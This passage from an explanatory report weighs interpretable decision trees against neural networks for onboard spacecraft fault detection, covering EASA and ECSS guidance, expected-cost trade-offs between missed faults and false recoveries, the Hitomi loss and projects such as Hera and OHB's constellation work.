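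The concept paper treats explainability separately. EASA wants developers, certification authorities and accident investigators to have enough insight into a system's design, and how much they need depends mainly on how critical the system is. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. It still does not exclude neural networks, and one of the paper's worked examples is a visual landing system that uses them. It also notes that high safety standards are pushing some applicants back toward knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules.

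In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists its subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA expects the proposal to maintain aviation's current level of safety. AIN's *easa opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes one of its aims as AI that is "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Operators can understand a system in this sense even if its model is not interpretable.

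The proposal is not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

A fault detector that acts without waiting for the ground resembles Level 3 (advanced automation), which this first proposal does not cover. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in June, in a draft third issue of the concept paper, and took comments until August 12. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which includes handwritten rules. The concept paper is guidance, so the draft does not require anyone to use them.

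EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that, in general, the evidence for an AI system should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on it, and that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context (EASA, 2026). It also warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The experiments on apartment prices and X-rays support that warning.

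The technical standard that should show developers how to comply is late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is preparing it with the American organization SAE under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. When ECSS was writing its handbook, it expected the standard in 2023. A later target of June 2026 also passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, due December 31, 2026. Supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027.

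ED-324 covers aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning, and EASA will probably accept compliance with it as one way of meeting EASA's rules. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's process as W-shaped, because it joins two of the V-shaped cycles common in engineering. In the first, developers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it on the flight hardware and verify it there, relying as far as possible on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254. A decision tree would fit the second cycle more easily, because its branches can be ordinary code.

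None of these documents, as published or described so far, requires an interpretable model. The ECSS handbook favors one where it performs well enough, while EASA asks for evidence and for explanations that suit the people who need them. A spacecraft team can therefore seek approval for a neural network, but it will need more evidence about the data, training and tests to make up for the missing links between requirements and code.

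## How a project weighs missed faults against false alarms

A spacecraft team that is free to fly either kind of detector must still decide which errors it can tolerate. On Astrone KI, the neural network missed far fewer faults than the decision tree but raised slightly more false alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often real faults occur.

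### Expected cost

A project can put both errors on one scale by estimating

Expected cost = (missed faults × cost of a missed fault) + (false recoveries × cost of a false recovery)

The costs can be in money, lost observing hours or any other unit. Only their ratio matters for ranking two detectors.

This example uses the inertial-unit scores from the Astrone KI comparison. Those scores count samples, but the example assumes that they also hold for whole faults and that every false alarm triggers a recovery. Out of 100 faults, the tree detects 75 and misses 25. Its precision is 0.98, so it also raises 75 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.5, false alarms. The CNN detects 96 faults and misses 4. Its precision is 0.97, so it raises 96 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 3.0, false alarms.

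Choosing the tree therefore means 21 more missed faults and about 1.4 fewer false recoveries. The tree does less total harm only if a false recovery is more than about 15 times as harmful as a missed fault. The table gives the total harm per 100 faults, counting each missed fault as 1.

| Cost of a false recovery | Tree | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
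| 50 | 101.5 | 152.5 |

The true break-even point could be anywhere from about 9 to about 40, because Gallon and colleagues rounded precision to two decimal places. Both models raise so few false alarms that a difference of half a percentage point in either model's precision matters. On the accelerometer, the break-even point is close to 100, although the tree was not trained on that sensor.

### What F0.5 rewards

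Few projects publish costs like these. Many use the F0.5 score instead, which counts a false alarm four times as heavily as a missed fault. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because unnecessary investigations take up a lot of engineering time. Gallon and colleagues tuned their later network with it because they consider it "paramount" to minimize false recoveries, which can interrupt the mission or even put the spacecraft in safe mode.

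On the inertial unit, the tree's F1 is 0.85 and the CNN's is 0.965, a gap of about 0.12. With F0.5, the scores are 0.923 and 0.968, and the gap shrinks to about 0.045. The CNN still scores higher, which fits the break-even calculation, since F0.5 weights false alarms four times as heavily as missed faults, well below the break-even ratio of 15.

An F-score, however, also depends on the number of correct detections, so it doesn't directly measure the losses from errors. The tree would have the higher F-score only with β below about 0.19, which means counting one false alarm as about 28 missed faults. A project that knows how much it loses from each kind of error should compare detectors by their total losses instead.

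Precision alone would be a poor guide. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the statistical detector Elliptic Envelope had perfect precision on 11 channels of ESA's Mission 2 but found only 7% of the events.

The ESA benchmark also shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Kotowski and colleagues rank detectors first by their F0.5 for whole events. On six channels of Mission 1, the Telemanom network found 89% of events with a precision of 15%. With pruning of weak detections, it found only 42%, but nearly every alarm was real. Per 100 events, pruning removed roughly 500 false alarms and added 47 missed events. (The number of false alarms is approximate because the benchmark also lowers precision when a detector flags a lot of normal time.)

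Pruning is therefore worthwhile if a false alarm does more than about a tenth as much harm as a missed event. That is almost certainly true if each alarm switches off a unit. If an operator can dismiss an alarm in two minutes, the network may be more useful without pruning, even though its F0.5 is then much lower.

### When faults are rare

The break-even of 15 applies only to data with the same share of faults as the test, where normal and faulty data were in balance. The precision to expect in flight is

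Precision = π × r / [π × r + (1 − π) × f]

where π is the share of samples that are faulty, r is the recall and f is the share of normal samples that the detector wrongly flags. If exactly half of the test samples were faulty, f was about 1.5% for the tree and 3.0% for the CNN.

The first row of the table uses the balanced test data, and the last uses the earlier example of one faulty sample in 10,000. The two rows in between use the shares of data points that Kotowski and colleagues annotated as events in the ESA missions, 1.80% and 0.58%. Those shares include planned events, so faults are rarer than they suggest.

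| Share of samples that are faulty | Tree's precision | CNN's precision | The tree costs less if a false alarm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 97% | 15 missed faults |
| 1.80% | 47% | 37% | 0.27 of a missed fault |
| 0.58% | 22% | 16% | 0.09 of a missed fault |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0015 of a missed fault |

With balanced data, the tree was the better choice only if false recoveries were extremely harmful. But in the last column, where one sample in 10,000 is faulty, the CNN would raise about 144 more false alarms than the tree and miss 0.21 fewer faults, so it is the better choice only if a missed fault is worse than about 680 false alarms.

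These are raw alarms, and persistency would stop many of them before they triggered a recovery, as it did for the CNN in simulation. If it removed 99.9% of both models' false alarms without losing any faults, the CNN would again be the better choice whenever a missed fault was more than about 0.7 times as harmful as a false recovery. The choice between the models can therefore depend on the few false alarms that survive persistency, which nobody has measured for the tree.

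In tests by Kotowski and colleagues on real telemetry from the six channels of Mission 1, a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbors found 75% of events, but fewer than one alarm in 1,000 was real.

A detector with high precision can also raise many false alarms. *AI-Based On-Board Reconfigurable FDIR and Lifetime Prediction for Constellations* (Brighenti and Caudepon, 2024) describes a learned detector for reaction wheels and their electronics. The Italian company SATE and the satellite maker OHB tested it on simulated data, where it had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.2% but flagged 9.5% of healthy orbits as faulty.

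Those figures are consistent only if about 86% of the test orbits contained a failure. A satellite in low Earth orbit completes about 15 orbits a day, nearly all of them without a failure. If each flagged orbit produced an alert, operators would get more than one false alert a day.

Yearly rates make the trade easier to judge. Suppose a gyroscope freezes once in ten years. With the inertial-unit recall figures, the CNN would miss 0.021 fewer faults a year than the tree. If a missed fault does as much harm as ten false recoveries, the CNN is the better choice as long as it causes fewer than 0.21 extra false recoveries a year, or about one every five years.

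### What a fallback changes

A missed fault costs less if the conventional monitoring chain catches it later. If the chain catches it in time with probability q, then

Cost of a missed fault = q × (cost of a late recovery) + (1 − q) × (cost of the damage)

Gallon and colleagues accept more missed faults in exchange for fewer false recoveries because they rely on q being close to 1 for stuck values.

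A small gap in the fallback can outweigh every other factor in the choice of detector. Suppose a late recovery is as bad as 5 false recoveries and losing the spacecraft is as bad as 10,000. On average, a missed fault is then as bad as 5 false recoveries if the fallback catches every miss, about 105 if it catches 99%, and about 1,005 if it catches 90%. With one faulty sample in 10,000 and no persistency, the CNN is the better choice only if a missed fault is worse than 680 false alarms. The tree would therefore be better with a 99% reliable fallback, and the CNN with a 90% reliable one.

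For some faults, q can be low. In the reaction-wheel tests, Brighenti and Caudepon found that standard FDIR had missed 82% of the mechanical and electronic failures that the learned detector correctly flagged.

Designers already weighed missed faults against false alarms when they set the fallback's limits. Airbus Defence and Space says the limits on the antenna that overheated in its ADAP study were so wide because the antenna's temperature normally varied a lot and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A learned detector is most useful where designers have loosened the conventional limits, but its misses also do the most harm there.

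The harm done by missed faults and false alarms also changes during a mission. According to Airbus Defence and Space, FDIR in normal operations aims mainly to keep the mission running, so an unnecessary safe mode does significant harm by interrupting service. During launch and early orbit there is no service to interrupt, and designers put the satellite's safety first. A project could use the same detector in both phases, with a shorter persistency during launch and early orbit. A landing may need another setting, because entering safe mode halfway down could be as dangerous as the fault.

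### A healthy sensor rejected on Hitomi

In March 2016, the Japanese space agency JAXA lost its X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi after the attitude control software rejected correct readings from a working sensor. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. The software used conventional rules that engineers could read. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened from telemetry and simulations:

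1. Hitomi finished turning toward a new target. Its star tracker started to supply the satellite's orientation, then dropped out for a few minutes. The software was still estimating the gyroscope's bias, a small constant error, and the interruption left this estimate far too high, at 21.7 degrees per hour.
2. With the wrong bias, the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. The reaction wheels acted against this rotation and set the satellite turning for real.
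3. The star tracker came back about four minutes after it had first started. By then its orientation differed from the calculated one by more than 1 degree, which the software treated as a star tracker fault. (At 21.7 degrees per hour, an error of 1 degree builds up in less than three minutes.) The software ignored the star tracker from then on.
4. Over the next six hours, the wheels stored more and more momentum. When they reached their limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Operators had uploaded wrong thruster settings a month earlier, so the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

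In the cost formula's terms, a false alarm about the star tracker caused a missed fault, because the software then had no correct measurement to reveal the rotation. The formula, however, adds up the two errors as if they were independent.

Hitomi's designers also accepted more missed faults to protect observing time. They did not use the satellite's Sun sensor for fault detection, although it could have shown that the satellite was pointing the wrong way. The sensor measured angles accurately over only 20 degrees, and normal observations could point the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun direction, so it might have triggered unnecessary safe modes. The designers considered an automatic check for a star tracker that had stopped updating the estimate, but left that job to ground operators. JAXA concluded that a Sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered an earlier safe mode that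 used the wheels instead of the thrusters.

Readable rules did not prevent the loss. Reviewers had noticed before launch that the bias estimate rose after each restart of the filter. They discussed changing the settings but decided against it, although some committee members disagreed. The case shows that a false alarm can do much more harm than the loss of a few hours of observation, since any recovery action may itself fail. It does not show whether a tree or a network would be safer, because no learned detector was involved. JAXA now advises projects to use an independent measurement, such as the Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels, when star tracker data are unavailable.

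### What projects have chosen

According to Brighenti and Caudepon, SATE and OHB set targets in advance for the reaction-wheel detector of more than 99% precision but only 90% recall. At exactly those values, the detector would miss ten out of 100 faults and raise about one false alert. The detector easily beat the recall target and narrowly missed the precision target.

Developers at the Czech company Huld gave up some detection performance, partly for explainability, when building a detector for Hera, an ESA asteroid mission launched in October 2024. They originally aimed to compare several kinds of learned detector and run one in real time on the LEON3 processor in Hera's onboard computer (Harwot, 2023, *HERA-IoD*). They started with telemetry from the Mars Express mission. By October 2025, they had four months of data from Hera's four reaction wheels, but no real anomalies. They tested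 their models by adding steady trends or random noise to normal telemetry.

A two-stage design scored best on both missions. A neural network first compresses each six-hour window of telemetry into a short code, and a nearest-neighbor search then compares that code with those of other windows. Málek explains that the team still moved to a single-stage network for Hera because the two-stage design needed artificial anomalies for training and its stages did not share one training objective. With a single network, engineers can also calculate how each input affects the anomaly score, which several explanation methods require.

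The team chose a version of Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a network that learns to place normal windows close to a central point. A window's distance from that point is its anomaly score. The model is still opaque, and the team lists explainability as future work, so they have given up some performance for explanations they do not yet have.

Hera's normal commands cause sudden spikes in the wheel data, which early models flagged as anomalies. The team found the normal windows with the highest anomaly scores and included them more often in retraining. It also added a second check, which compares each window's score with the scores of known normal windows. Two ways of combining the results lead to different errors:

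- The strategy that the team calls "reckless" raises an alarm only if the network and the second check agree.
- The "cautious" strategy raises one if either of them indicates an anomaly, or if the network's confidence is low. It misses fewer anomalies but raises more false alarms.

The strategies' names imply that missing an anomaly is worse than raising a false alarm. But when an alarm switches off equipment, as on Astrone KI, the "reckless" strategy would often be safer.

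Phillips chose explainable temperature alerts from the start for Delfi Twin, the small-satellite mission at TU Delft. Small satellites often record more telemetry than they can send to Earth, so operators may have to judge an alert without seeing most of the data behind it. A short explanation sent with the alert therefore helps them more than it would help someone with the full record. The detector also ignores brief spikes and reports only lasting deviations, so fewer alerts take up the radio link. Phillips stress-tested the detector by replaying real telemetry from another small satellite, FUNcube-1, but has not yet tested the detector in flight.

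OHB is leading a larger ESA project for telecommunications constellations, which runs from September 2025 to August 2027. *AI4FDIR*, a project description from the German research institute fortiss, gives the goal as cutting both outage time and the time to restore service by a factor of ten. Fortiss is testing convolutional networks on Akida, a low-power processor modeled loosely on the brain. The description sets no target for interpretability.

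Outage time is a good unit for the expected-cost formula because missed faults and false recoveries both interrupt service. If a missed fault takes a satellite out of service for ten hours and a false recovery takes it out for 30 minutes, one missed fault causes as much outage time as 20 false recoveries.

### Processor limits

Onboard computers can usually run a small network. The Hera detector needs 15.78 kilobytes of working memory on the LEON3, and it uses one sample every 640 seconds, so even a slow processor has plenty of time. Delfi Twin's detector also ran with time and memory to spare on a small microcontroller. Software was the harder problem on Hera. Málek reports that the team had to write a patch because the processor stores numbers in a different byte order from the one the machine-learning library requires.

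Larger detectors can need more computing power than older onboard computers provide. Brighenti and Caudepon estimate that the reaction-wheel detector needs a processor rated above 150 DMIPS, a rough measure of computing speed. An older OHB onboard computer provides about 100, while each core of the newer GR740 provides more than 400. They warn that DMIPS is unreliable for comparing different processor designs. For Astrone KI, Airbus planned a separate module to run the learned detectors. A decision tree of depth 6 would hardly need one, since it makes at most six comparisons per sample once its features are computed.

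Fitting a network to its hardware can also change which errors it makes. Koch, Krstova and colleagues (2023), in *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System*, give detailed results for the ADAP networks:

| Network | Faulty samples found | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-and-roll sensor, original | 75% | 10% |
| Pitch-and-roll sensor, compressed | 74% | 56% |
| Pitch-and-roll sensor, compressed and retrained | 65% | 33% |
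| Antenna, original | 92% | 7% |
| Antenna, on the ADAP hardware | 93% | 29% |

Compressing the pitch-and-roll network barely changed its recall but made false alarms more than five times as common. The antenna network also raised far more false alarms on the ADAP hardware, perhaps because another component interfered with its memory. A project that checked only recall would have approved both versions.

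The same tests weaken one piece of evidence for tree-based models, which is that XGBoost slightly outperformed two neural networks at predicting ADAP's recurring sensor disturbance. Koch and colleagues found that one of those networks detected only 6% of anomalous samples in the test data, which they attribute to overfitting. Slightly outperforming that network is little evidence of how well either model would work in flight.

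### Flight record

Very few learned fault detectors have flown. In 2023, Koch and colleagues reported that the French space agency CNES was testing one, NOSTRADAMUS, on board OPS-SAT, but they gave no results from orbit. NOSTRADAMUS uses one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around normal telemetry and flag anything outside it. With many inputs, that boundary is about as hard to interpret as a neural network.

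In October 2025, the Hera detector had yet to run on the second core of the spacecraft's computer. Málek describes the system as "nearly production-ready". None of these projects has reported how often its detector would trigger a false recovery in flight, the number most needed for the expected-cost formula.

### Conditions that favor each kind of detector

A small decision tree is the better choice when a project can name the fault it wants to catch and describe its signature in a few features, as with a gyroscope that freezes without noise. The case for the tree is stronger if the conventional chain reliably catches what the tree misses. It is also stronger if the spacecraft is the only one of its kind, because a single spacecraft provides little healthy flight data for measuring a network's false alarms. That makes it more useful to be able to work out from the tree's rules when it would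 raise one. The project should also compare the tree with hand-set thresholds, which may do just as well.

A neural network makes more sense when a missed fault can do lasting damage before the conventional chain reacts, and when the fault appears only in the relationship between several signals or over a long period. Its false recoveries should do little harm and be reversible. Switching between two gyroscopes with a third in reserve meets that condition, while firing thrusters does not. Constellations suit networks well because 20 identical satellites collect 20 years of healthy telemetry in one year. With that much data, a year of shadow operation could be enough to confirm that a network stays within a limit of one false recovery every five years. A single satellite would need well over a decade.

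Explanations are most useful when an alarm goes to people who have time to investigate. If an explanation helps an engineer dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes instead of two hours, the project can accept more false alarms. But a misleading explanation could persuade the engineer to dismiss a real fault. The project should count those cases as missed faults when it compares the network with a tree.

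A spacecraft can carry both kinds of detector. The tree could trigger recovery actions on its own, while the network only sends warnings to the ground. The trade-off between missed faults and false alarms then differs for each detector, because a false warning takes up an engineer's time and a false recovery switches off working equipment. The project could later let the network trigger a particular recovery action, once its false warnings had proved rare enough for that action.
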